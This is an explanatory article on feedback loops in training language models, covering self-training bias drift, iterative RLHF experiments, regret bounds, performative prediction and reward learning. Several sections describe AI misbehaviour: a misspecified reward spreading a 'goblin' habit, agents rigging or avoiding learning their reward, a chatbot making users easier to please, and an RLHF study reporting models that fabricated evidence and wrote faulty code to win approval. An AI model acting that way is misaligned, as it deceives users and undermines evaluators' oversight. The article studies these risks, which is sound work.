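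Finetuning on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%. The researchers then trained the model on its own articles for ten generations, and the share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth. A simple return to the prior would have moved the share back towards 47%, so something else must have added to the slant. One possible cause is that the model always wrote its most likely next word, so a word that was only slightly more likely than the others was chosen every time. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also saw a rise when the model sampled its words. They also carried the weights over between generations, but that alone had little effect in Roe and colleagues' experiments.

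A simulation in the same study reproduces the contrast between copying and preferring. A simple distribution fitted to its own samples by ordinary maximum likelihood stayed almost unchanged over the generations, but when the fitting gave more weight to samples with high probability under a biased earlier model, the distribution drifted steadily towards that model's bias.

Some of the measured slant may be an artefact, because the classifier was trained on articles written by people and the text was largely incoherent by generation ten. It rated one late article, mostly the words "the president" repeated, as 58% likely to be right-leaning.

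Mixing 10% of the human articles into each generation brought the right-leaning share down to 41.9% by the end. With the same mixing in a run that began with only centrist articles, the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. All the human articles in that run were centrist, so the model was moving towards its human data, and the rise doesn't mean that the mixing failed.

A newer study, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), found that a different bias grew. It measures how unequally a model recognises the occupations of men and women from their biographies. The gap stayed at roughly 11 to 13 points when models trained repeatedly on human text, but reached between 14 and 20 when they trained on synthetic text. It usually widened before the models' general knowledge declined much, so a developer who watched only for falling test scores could miss it.

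### The goblins in GPT-5

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a trait that spread across commercial models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin", mostly in metaphors, rose by 175%, and it rose further with GPT-5.4. The company traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as common per response with that personality as without it.

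The cause was a misspecified reward. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI also describes a loop in which the model's answers, including those that mentioned goblins, became finetuning data and strengthened the habit. It found many such answers in the finetuning data for GPT-5.5, which never offered the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4.

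OpenAI did not measure how much of the increase came from reused answers and how much from the reward. GPT-5.5 began training before the company had found the cause, so its mentions of goblins do not clearly show that text alone passed on the trait. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. It also added an instruction to suppress these words when GPT-5.5 is used in Codex, its coding tool.

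## Loops that take in outside evidence each round

In a closed loop, a wrong preference grows or fades exactly as a right one does. Fresh human judgements break this symmetry, because people can reject an answer that the inferred reward scores highly. The usual argument that errors wash out over repeated rounds goes like this:

1. The inferred reward scores some responses too highly.
2. Optimisation makes the policy give those responses more often.
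3. The next batch of comparisons therefore contains many of them, and the judges mostly reject them.
4. The refitted reward scores them lower, and the next optimisation makes them rare again.

The odd response from earlier has a target reward of 0.1, while every other response has 0.5. The first reward model scores it at 0.73, and the reference model gives it once in a thousand answers. If the designers sample 1,000 pairs of answers from the reference model, only about 2 compare the odd response with an ordinary one. After optimisation with β = 0.05, the policy gives the odd response 9% of the time, so about 165 of 1,000 pairs sampled from the policy make that comparison. The odd response should win about 92 of these under the inferred reward but only about 66 under the target reward, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. Once the designers correct the score, the odd response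 almost disappears in the next round.

Optimising harder would have made the error more difficult to correct. With β = 0.02, the policy gives the odd response 99% of the time, so nearly every pair contains it twice. Only about 20 pairs in 1,000 carry any information about it. The odd response should win 8 of these instead of the predicted 11, a difference that could easily be noise.

The argument has four premises. The labels must reflect the target reward, since judges who liked the odd response would only confirm the error. The reward model must be able to represent the target reward. The new comparisons must cover the responses that the reward model scores incorrectly. The designers must also keep the old comparisons, because once the odd response has become rare, new batches contain almost no evidence about it, and a reward model fitted only to the latest batch could overrate it again.

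New comparisons cover overrated responses much better than underrated ones. Suppose the reference model gives some response 1% of the time and β is 0.5. If the inferred reward wrongly puts this response 1 above the rest, it appears about 139 times among the 2,000 answers in the next 1,000 pairs. If the reward wrongly puts it 1 below the rest, it appears about 3 times. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) raises this problem for the best response, which a policy may never try if it explores only through its own randomness. A loop can therefore stop exploiting a flaw in the reward long before it finds better answers.

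### From video clips to weekly rounds

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built such a loop for Atari games and simulated robots. The policy trained on the current reward while people compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and the reward model kept training on all the comparisons so far. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

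"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested whether the timing of feedback mattered by collecting all of it at the start of training. In Pong, the agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced very long rallies. The comparisons had come from an early agent that played very differently, so they could not show what was wrong with the later agent's play.

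Their fitting method also corrects for one kind of misspecification by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. In the earlier example, where one click in ten is random, fitting A's 70.8% share of wins with this assumption recovers the original lead of 1, rather than 0.89. The correction depends on the assumed rate being roughly right.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used repeated rounds to train a language-model assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their existing comparisons included few answers in the very high score range, towards which optimisation moves the policy. Comparisons of the improved models' answers filled in that range. They also worried that reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, which makes the new data less varied too. The same difficulty arises with the odd response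 at β = 0.02.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) report in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that both this project and Meta's LLaMA 2 typically ran a round each week, with crowdworkers talking to the newest models. LLaMA 2's developers started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the training mixture throughout.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

These projects aimed to build good assistants, so they are not controlled tests of what happens to the errors. Wolf and colleagues ran such a test on a small scale. Their policy was Pythia 410M, which they first fine-tuned on example answers. A reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the comparisons, and models with 70 million or 160 million parameters learned from those labels. In each of four rounds, the researchers collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions and then trained the policy for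 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every set-up with eight random seeds.

With β = 0.0001, the KL penalty subtracted only 0.02 from the reward of a policy 200 nats from the reference model, so it would have done little to prevent over-optimisation.

They varied three design choices:

| Choice | Options | Outcome after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to fit the reward | Latest batch; a sample from all batches, no larger than one batch; all batches together | All batches together worked best |
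| Reward to optimise | Latest reward model; the average or the minimum of all models' scores; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with 70M reward models |
| Starting weights of the policy | The original fine-tuned model; the last policy; a point between the two | The original model was the most reliable |

When each round used all the batches together and restarted from the original model, the gap between the inferred reward and the judge's score shrank each round. In the first round, the judge's score collapsed once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the original model, and ended below zero. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at such distances with every method of choosing comparisons. Most of the improvement came early, and most methods gained little after the third round. Some over-optimisation remained in every set-up.

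The comparison also covered the full distribution of the two models' scores, because averages can hide errors on the highest-scoring answers. The difference between the distributions fell at first, as the policy approached the kind of answers in the training data, then rose again as it moved away from them. This rise appeared in all four rounds and was steepest in the first.

The advantage of using all the comparisons was clearest between 50 and 200 nats. Most of it seems to come from having more data, since by the fourth round this method had four times as many comparisons as the others. Keeping evidence of earlier mistakes seems to contribute less, because the equal-sized sample also contained old comparisons and did only slightly better than the latest batch alone.

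With 70M models, combining reward models was a poor substitute for pooling their comparison data. At 160M, averaging the reward models' scores or taking the lowest score worked much better, and by the fourth round both methods came close to matching pooling all the comparisons.

The starting weights in each round determined whether the policy could recover from an early mistake. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights over-optimised again in round two, and their average score from the judge stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Policies that restarted improved every round, with comparisons sampled in the same way. So a better reward was not enough to repair the policy. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of randomness during the long training. When a policy gives almost the same answer every time, its answers earn similar rewards, which leaves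 little for training to reinforce. Starting between the old and new weights gave steady improvement on average but did not rescue the runs that had over-optimised badly.

If the last policy also becomes the reference model, errors from noisy labels can build up as they did in the closed loops. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes this risk for repeated DPO.

The study provides limited evidence about biased judges because its judge defined the target reward. The labels were correct by construction, and the errors came from too few comparisons, comparisons of the wrong kinds of answer, and perhaps the small size of the reward models. The experiment therefore shows a loop repairing gaps in its data. If the 7B judge favoured long answers, the loop would have learned that bias more accurately each round, and the measured gap would still have shrunk. The study also doesn't cover judges whose views the model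 changes, or policies that steer later reward updates, which *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) analyses.

Keeping old comparisons can also slow the correction. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports a loop in which the original preference data favoured an unwanted bias. Each round sampled four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts from the best model so far, had GPT-4.1 rank them, added the rankings to the old data and trained again from the initial model. In rounds two and three, the bias rose towards 100% much as it had in round one. It rose more slowly in round four, and the loop largely suppressed it only in round five. By then the answers' win rate was also improving less than before. The original data would still make up a quarter of the total in round four if each new batch were the same size. Wolf and colleagues' experiment ran for four rounds, which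 would have been too few to see this error fade.

### How much of the data has to be fresh

The bound from Tang and colleagues helps to explain why even a modest share of fresh comparisons makes a difference. It is the reward's training error, ε, times a multiplier that was about 32 for the odd response. Their theory allows the training data to come from a mixture of policies, so suppose that a share c comes from the policy in question. No response can then be more than 1/c times as common under the policy as in the data, which keeps the multiplier to at most

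1/√c

When a quarter of the data is fresh, as in round four of a loop that keeps everything, the multiplier is at most 2. Using only the latest batch would lower it to 1, but ε would probably be larger because there would be less data. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, training on only the latest batch gave a consistently close match to the spread of the judge's scores in round four, but it produced worse policies than training on all the data.

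This guarantee applies to the policy that supplied the fresh answers. The next optimisation produces a different policy, which may give responses that no batch contains, so the data are always one round behind. Tang and colleagues also split the multiplier into one part for prompts and another for responses. New answers to old prompts reduce only the response part, so errors can still be large when users ask about unfamiliar subjects.

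Some of the benefit is available without new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats over-optimisation as a mismatch between the answers people labelled and the answers the policy now gives. It repeatedly corrects the reward model for this mismatch using the existing labels, and reaches a higher final reward where ordinary training stagnates. The correction cannot help with responses that are missing from the labelled data.

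### Noise averages out and misspecification stays

The two-answer example shows how differently two kinds of error behave in an open loop. The target reward puts A ahead by 1, β is 0.5, and the best policy gives A 88% of the time. Each round adds 100 comparisons of A with B. Regret now counts the KL charge as well as the target reward, which makes a policy's regret equal to β times its KL divergence from the best policy. Adding it up over all rounds gives the cumulative regret:

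| Cumulative regret after | Noise, all batches kept | Noise, latest batch only | Random clicks, ignored by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 0.016 | 0.053 | 0.015 |
| 100 rounds | 0.028 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 rounds | 0.040 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

In the first two columns, the annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and the only error is sampling noise. One batch has too many wins for A and another has too few, but because the batches are independent, these errors increasingly cancel as the pool grows. Regret in a single round is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons so far, so total regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. If the designers discard old batches, the errors don't cancel, and regret in every round is as high as in the first.

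The last column leaves out noise and returns to the case where one label in ten is a random click, which the fit does not account for. Every batch gives the same wrong lead of 0.89, so pooling them does not help. The policy gives A 85% of the time, and each round adds 0.0015 to the regret, however many comparisons have come in. The error in the reward stays at 0.11, but cumulative regret rises because the same error adds to it every round.

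The loop may oscillate if the reward model cannot express the target reward. Suppose answers can be short, medium or long, with a target reward of 1 for medium and 0 for the others, and the reward model can only add a fixed amount for each step up in length. The first comparisons happen to be between short and medium answers, so the fitted amount is +1. If the reference model gives all three lengths equally often and β is 0.2, the new policy gives long answers 99% of the time. Almost all the informative comparisons in the next batch are then between medium and long answers, and the fitted amount becomes nearly −1. The policy switches to short answers, and the next batch makes the fitted amount positive again.

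If each round uses only its latest batch, the swings continue indefinitely, even with unlimited comparisons per round. With β = 0.5, each swing is about 60% as large as the last, so they die out. Keeping all the batches makes the fitted amount settle near zero, but the policy then gives medium answers a third of the time, when the best policy would give them 99% of the time. Wolf and colleagues raise the possibility that repeated rounds replace one form of over-optimisation with another, and this is a simple way for that to happen, though their own experiments showed steady improvement.

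### Regret bounds

Theorists have proved similar results for much more general rewards, assuming that the target reward is among those the learner considers. In most of this work, the learner adds a single comparison each round, then exactly refits the reward and exactly optimises the policy. One of Wolf and colleagues' rounds is therefore closer to 1,000 of these rounds, but it updates the policy only once.

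Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, present a bound by Cen and colleagues for rewards that are weighted sums of d known features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the cumulative regret after T rounds is at most

exp(2R + R/β) × √(κdT)

where R limits the size of the weights and κ measures the mismatch between two fixed policies that the method uses. Average regret per round therefore falls at least as fast as 1/√T. The exponential factor can be enormous, however. With R = 1, it is 55 at β = 0.5 and about 163,000 at β = 0.1.

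Cen and colleagues' method is deliberately optimistic: when several rewards fit the comparisons about equally well, it favours those under which the policy could do better, so the loop tries responses it might be underrating. Later work found that this optimism is not always necessary. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) recounts Wu and colleagues' result that cumulative regret grows only as log T for the plain loop, which refits the reward to all the comparisons and optimises it against the original reference model.

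The KL penalty does the exploring. If all rewards lie between −B and B, the optimal policy gives every response at least

exp(−2B/β)

times its probability under the reference model. With B = 1 and β = 0.5, this is 1.8%, so even a badly underrated response keeps appearing and the labels eventually correct its score. With β = 0.1 it is about two billionths. The guarantee and the warning about responses that never appear are both right, then, but they apply to penalties of different strength. At the β that Wolf and colleagues used, the formula gives essentially no protection.

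Kang proves a stronger but narrower result. When the learner chooses whichever answer the inferred reward ranks first, the total reward it loses stays below a fixed limit however long the loop runs. This is because the chance of ranking the wrong answer first falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, and the sum of such a series is finite. In a simulation with six possible answers, mistakes had almost disappeared before the hundredth comparison.

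The proof assumes that the best answer beats every other by some minimum margin under each reward the learner considers. This assumption often fails for open-ended prompts, which can have many answers of nearly equal quality, though choosing a slightly worse answer in those cases loses little reward.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, drop the assumption that the learner's set of rewards contains the target. Let ζ be the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the best reward in the set. Their bound on the cumulative regret has the form

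(1/β) × (D × log T + T × ζ²)

up to constants, where D describes how complicated the set of rewards is. (The logarithm also includes the number of rewards and the confidence level.) The first term is the cost of learning from noisy feedback, and its average per round goes to zero. The second adds the same amount every round, so the bound on average regret never falls below about ζ²/β. With ζ = 0.1 and β = 0.5 that is 0.02, and only a richer set of rewards or a stronger KL penalty lowers it.

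This is an upper limit, so a particular loop may do better. The theorem also covers only some kinds of misspecification. It assumes that the learner observes a numerical reward for each response, with noise that averages to zero around the target. Hong and colleagues leave learning from comparisons to future work. A judge who consistently prefers flattery would violate the noise assumption, and the loop could learn to flatter even with ζ = 0.

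Wolf and colleagues point to a result about repeated retraining under which a loop converges on a reward that another round would leave unchanged, with the distance to it shrinking by a constant factor each round. No theorem of this kind guarantees that a real neural network will converge. Among other conditions, a small change in the reward must cause only a small change in the policy's answers, which is generally not true of reinforcement learning. With β = 0.02, lowering the odd response's score from 0.73 to 0.63 reduces its share of answers from 99% to 40%.

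### Expert answers that never change

Outside evidence can keep correcting a loop even if nobody adds to it. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) use a method called RARO to train a language model on a fixed set of questions with expert answers. The policy answers a question, and a critic compares its answer with the expert's. The critic gets a reward for identifying the expert's answer, and the policy gets one when the critic picks the policy's answer instead. If the critic declares a tie, both get a partial reward. One language model plays both roles and keeps training in both, so the reward keeps changing while the expert answers stay the same.

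In the underlying theory, each update changes the reward in proportion to

(average over expert answers) − (average over policy answers)

where the averages are of the direction in which the reward's parameters would have to move to score an answer higher. Suppose that in the two-answer example the experts give A 88% of the time, and an inferred lead of 1.39 has made the policy give it 94% of the time. The policy now gives A too often, so the update lowers A's reward. This continues until the policy also gives A 88% of the time, when the lead is 1 and the error of 0.39 has gone. In a closed loop, that error would have stayed for ever.

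But this loop can only be as accurate as its fixed evidence. If a set of 100 expert answers happened to contain 94 As, the policy would settle at 94%, and more rounds would not help. New comparisons would average out this sampling error, but with fixed demonstrations it pushes the policy in the same direction every round, much as misspecification does.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown puzzles (with four numbers and a target of 24), on the general mathematics problems of the DeepMath dataset, and on writing poems. All figures are percentages, and the one for poetry is the share of poems that GPT-5 preferred to the expert's:

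| | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poetry, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Supervised training on the expert answers | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Repeated DPO, best of three rounds | 40.4 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

Repeated DPO started from the supervised model and always labelled the expert's answer as preferred over the policy's. It used the same expert answers as RARO but made the mathematics score worse, so expert answers in the loop do not guarantee improvement. RARO came close to the results of training with a checker on Countdown, but scored almost nine points lower on the harder mathematics problems.

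The critic trains on a mixture of new and old policy answers. When Cai and colleagues removed the old ones, a 1.5B model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with supervised training alone. This was the largest drop from removing any single component. They included the old answers to stop the critic from forgetting what it had learned, which is also the reason for keeping old comparisons in RLHF.

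Letting the critic declare a tie matters most when training is going well. As the policy's answers approach the expert's, the critic has more trouble telling them apart, and forcing it to guess would turn the reward into noise. Without ties, accuracy was 38.6%.

The critic is also trained as if the expert's answer were always the right choice. This does little harm on mathematics problems where the expert's answer is correct. In poetry, GPT-5 preferred a quarter of the 7B model's poems to the expert's, but the critic still received its full reward only for choosing the expert's poem. If a better poem is recognisably different from the expert's, a well-trained critic will mark it down, and further rounds will train the policy to avoid it.

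## When the model changes the feedback it is trained on

New comparisons can correct an inferred reward as long as the judges' standards stay the same. But people who use a model every day may come to like its style, believe its mistakes or stop checking its answers. Even a reward that predicts their later judgements perfectly can then move further from the target reward with every round. More data can't correct this form of misspecification, because the inference relies on the false assumption that the judgements don't depend on the model.

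### Retraining on data that the model has altered

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on the latest loans, the data partly reflect the model's earlier predictions.

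*Performative Prediction* studies a loop: deploy a model, collect the resulting data, fit a new model to those data and repeat. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on data collected after deploying it gives the same model.

To see when the loop reaches such a point, take two models whose parameters are a distance of 1 apart. The *sensitivity* is the most by which their resulting data can differ, measured as the average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. Different data change the slope of the loss, and the *smoothness* limits how large that change can be. Retraining then moves each model to the lowest point of its loss. A sharply curved loss has a lowest point that is hard to shift, and the *strong convexity* is the least curvature that the loss has anywhere. After retraining, the distance between the two models is therefore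 at most

sensitivity × smoothness / strong convexity

The loop's amplification factor is at most the sensitivity times the smoothness divided by the strong convexity. If this bound is below one, the loop converges to a single stable point.

Suppose the smoothness is 1.5 times the strong convexity. With a sensitivity of 0.5, each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most 0.75, so ten rounds remove at least 94% of the initial distance. With a sensitivity of 0.8, that bound rises to 1.2. The theorem then no longer guarantees convergence, and its bound permits the distance to grow up to about sixfold in ten rounds.

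The condition is tight, because some loops reach the limit exactly. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts a single number θ with a squared loss, and the outcome is always 1 + sensitivity × θ. The best new prediction is the latest outcome, so

next θ = sensitivity × θ + 1

This has the same form as the one-line error model, with the sensitivity as the amplification factor. The smoothness and the strong convexity are equal here. At a sensitivity of 0.75, the predictions settle at 4. At 1.2, predictions that start from zero rise to 1, 2.2 and 3.64, and keep growing.

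If the loss has no curvature, retraining can fail to converge even when the sensitivity is tiny. With a linear loss, for example, it can jump between −1 and 1 for ever. To allow for sampling noise, the theorem for finite samples halves the permitted sensitivity, from two thirds to one third in the example above, so it doesn't cover the case of 0.5. Even where it applies, it guarantees only that retraining ends up near the stable point.

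Neural networks generally don't have strongly convex losses, so nobody can calculate a language model's amplification factor from this formula. But any such loop still involves the two influences that the formula multiplies, which are how much the model changes people's feedback and how much a change in that feedback alters the next trained model.

### How a stronger penalty helps

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the theory to agents whose policy changes both the rewards and how the environment responds to actions. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) gives chatbots as a standard example, because a chatbot's policy can affect what its users prefer.

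Mandal and colleagues add a penalty that discourages the agent from concentrating on a few states and actions. They prove that retraining converges if the penalty's weight is above a threshold that rises with the environment's sensitivity. The factor in their convergence bound is the threshold divided by the weight, so doubling the weight halves the factor.

The threshold can be impractically high. In a problem with 10 states and a discount factor of 0.9, where only the rewards respond to the policy (with a sensitivity of 0.01), the required penalty weight is about 76,000. If rewards are at most 1, a penalty that large would leave them almost no influence on the agent's behaviour. The threshold is a worst-case condition, though, and a much weaker penalty may be enough in practice.

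Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, prove a similar result for problems with very many states. Their result also requires that the way actions lead to new states not depend too strongly on the policy, because part of their factor doesn't shrink no matter how large the penalty is.

The KL penalty can have the same effect in the two-answer example. Suppose people become fonder of whichever answer they see more often, so that the judges' lead for A is

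1 + 0.3 × (the policy's log-odds of A)

As before, the target lead is 1 and the reference model is evenly split. Each round measures the judges' current lead exactly and then optimises the policy against the original reference model. The amplification factor is 0.3/β:

| β | Factor | Lead in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
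| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 2.31 | 2.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 7.44 | Grows without limit |

With β = 0.5, the loop converges, but to a policy that gives A 99.3% of the time instead of 88%. The error arises because each policy changes the judges' preferences before the next round measures them, even though every round measures them correctly.

Calling the extra 1.5 an error assumes that the target reward is what people preferred before the model influenced them. If they would endorse their new preferences on reflection, the target may have changed too. The comparison data can't show which view is right, because it would be the same either way.

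### Stable points and good points

A stable policy is the best response to the environment it has created, but a different policy might have created a better environment. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively optimal* if it does best when each model is evaluated on the data that results from its own use.

Mandal and colleagues give an example with two actions, a and b. If the agent chooses a with probability θ, the reward is 0.5 − 0.2θ for a and 0.5 + 0.2θ for b, where 0.2 is one possible strength of the effect. The best policy chooses a with probability 0.25 and gets an average reward of 0.525. But under that policy the reward is 0.55 for b and only 0.45 for a, so retraining makes the agent stop choosing a. The reward for b then falls to 0.5, and the agent ends up at a stable point with that average reward.

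A loop can also leave the policy unchanged. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) simulated an agent with four actions in each of five states. The reward for each action equalled the policy's probability of choosing it, and the agent also received a bonus for randomness. The agent started by choosing every action 25% of the time, so every action had a reward of 0.25. Retraining treated those rewards as fixed, and when all rewards are equal, the bonus makes the uniform policy the best one, so the policy never changed.

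Always choosing the same action would have earned 1 per step, compared with 0.94 for the uniform policy, including its bonus. Chen and Huang's own algorithm found a better policy by testing small variations and measuring what each earned after the environment responded. With their settings, this took about 800,000 policy evaluations, which is easy in a simulation but hardly possible with real users.

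Developers also probably should not want the performatively optimal policy when the environment consists of people. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the problem, perhaps unintentionally, with a biased coin. In one version, the model gives heads a probability of 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. Retraining settles at θ = 0.25, where the model predicts 75%, the coin lands heads 75% of the time, and the average squared error is 0.1875. The optimal model has θ = 1/3 and a lower error of 0.1833, although it predicts 83% for a coin that lands heads only 77% of the time. Its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more one-sided and therefore easier to predict.

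A chatbot could earn more approval by making its users easier to please. Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of point for models that alter their own data. At a stable point, retraining on the altered data leaves the model unchanged. At an optimal point, the model has the lowest loss any model could have on the data it would itself produce. They prove that stable and optimal points lie close together when the data's sensitivity to the model is low enough compared with the strong convexity of the loss. But both definitions measure loss on the altered data, so neither point needs to be close to the target reward.

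### Steering the reward

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, consider an agent that learns its reward while trying to maximise it. They call the learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change, on average, which reward it ends up with. The process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment determine the reward, so the agent can only discover it.

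Their main example is a child who chooses a career by asking one parent for advice. The same structure can arise with a writing assistant that needs to know whether a user wants praise or criticism of a draft. Praise is easy and earns 10 if the user wants it, while good criticism is hard and earns only 1. The assistant can ask a leading question ("You're happy with it, aren't you?") or an open one, and it treats the answer as final. There are three kinds of user:

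| The user's answer | Chance of "praise" after the leading question | After the open question | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the wording | 100% | 0% | Riggable |
| Reflects a settled wish, equally likely to be either | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Is a separate coin toss for each wording | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |

With the first user, the assistant can expect 10 points from the leading question and 1 from the open one, so it asks the leading question. It would do so even if that question lowered its score by 1 point under every reward it might learn, because 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues show that riggable learning can lead an agent to accept an outcome that is worse under every reward it might learn.

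With both the second and third users, the assistant expects a reward of 5.5 from either question. Asking the second user reveals what they already wanted. But the third user may have been about to say "praise" to one question and "criticism" to the other, in which case the choice of question determines the reward.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because if a fact determines the reward, gathering evidence can't shift the agent's average belief in a direction it chooses, just as choosing a different accurate test can't make a disease rarer. The converse holds only in part. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same best behaviour, but its rewards may be strange. In the third case, the reward for a user who would say "praise" to both questions would have to be 1.5 times the praise reward minus half the criticism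 reward.

So an unriggable process can still be unsafe. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. The agent can swap the two rewards before the toss. Each reward still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable, but after a swap the agent earns its reward by losing, which is much easier.

An agent may also avoid learning. In one simulation, either parent would have told the agent to pursue the harder goal, but it asked neither, remained undecided and pursued the easier one. This was worth 4.9 by the agent's own uncertain standard, but −0.1 by the reward that either parent would have named.

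Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on what the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but someone then has to work out what people would have said under that policy. They warn that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

Ordinary RLHF gives a policy less incentive to steer its reward than these examples do, because the reward model usually stays fixed during each optimisation. An answer gets no extra reward for making the next round's judges more lenient, though it may do so by accident if the qualities that score well also make people less critical. The policy would have a direct incentive to do this if a single optimisation covered several rounds of feedback.

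### What happens with real people

The available evidence covers only parts of the feedback loop. To observe all of it, researchers would have to follow people through several rounds in which a model changed their judgements and developers retrained it on those judgements.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study whether users and models can reinforce each other's beliefs until a false one becomes permanent. In their mathematical model, an AI and N − 1 users estimate an unknown number. Each user keeps making noisy measurements and combines them with the AI's latest estimate, which gets a weight of λ₂. The AI forms that estimate by combining the users' beliefs, each with a weight of λ₁. The users treat it as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence again and again. Each trip from the users to the AI and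 back multiplies the weight of old evidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

Everyone converges on the truth if this product is below one, but becomes confident in a false value if it is above one. With 100 users and both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, and after 20 trips a measurement counts about 45 times, so new measurements can't outweigh the early ones.

Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so lock-in may be less certain than this suggests for a chatbot with millions of users. If the AI gave all its users combined the weight of a single user, the product would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require users to trust the AI more than their own measurements.

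They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano as users and another copy as a supposed expert that summarised the users' beliefs back to them. On all four topics, taken from a debating forum, the users converged on a position near one end of the scale. On one topic, their average view moved from about 0.5 to 0.9 in 200 rounds. The simulation did run for repeated rounds, but without real people and without retraining any model. Since the same model played every part, its own biases may explain where the beliefs ended up, much as a chain of learners returns to its prior. The simulated users also received no new evidence that could have corrected them.

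The third part of the study used real conversations from 167,062 people who used ChatGPT through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. At all three model updates with enough data, the trend turned downwards on the main measure, although another measure showed the opposite for one update. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, updates appeared to reduce variety on all six measures, but only two of the effects were statistically significant.

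These data cover several real updates, so they are closer to a repeated loop than the simulation is. They don't show that users' beliefs became less accurate, or that the new versions had learned from feedback that earlier versions had influenced. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as early-stage and are not certain why variety fell.

There is more direct evidence about people's judgements, but only for a single round. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to evaluate answers that a model gave before and after RLHF. The model answered questions about long passages, and evaluators had three minutes to check each answer. It also wrote programs, which evaluators had ten minutes each to test. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer.

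RLHF hardly changed how often the models were right, but people approved their work more often:

| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, task-specific reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts before RLHF | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Wrong verdicts after RLHF | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |

The trained models made up evidence for wrong answers or wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests. If developers had used the verdicts in the 58.5% column as labels for a second round, most would have been wrong.

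However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found major bugs in the code, which they describe in their ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They conclude that the bugs made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit, and may explain much of the result. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. But for now, the percentages are weak evidence of how much one round of normal RLHF impairs human judgement.

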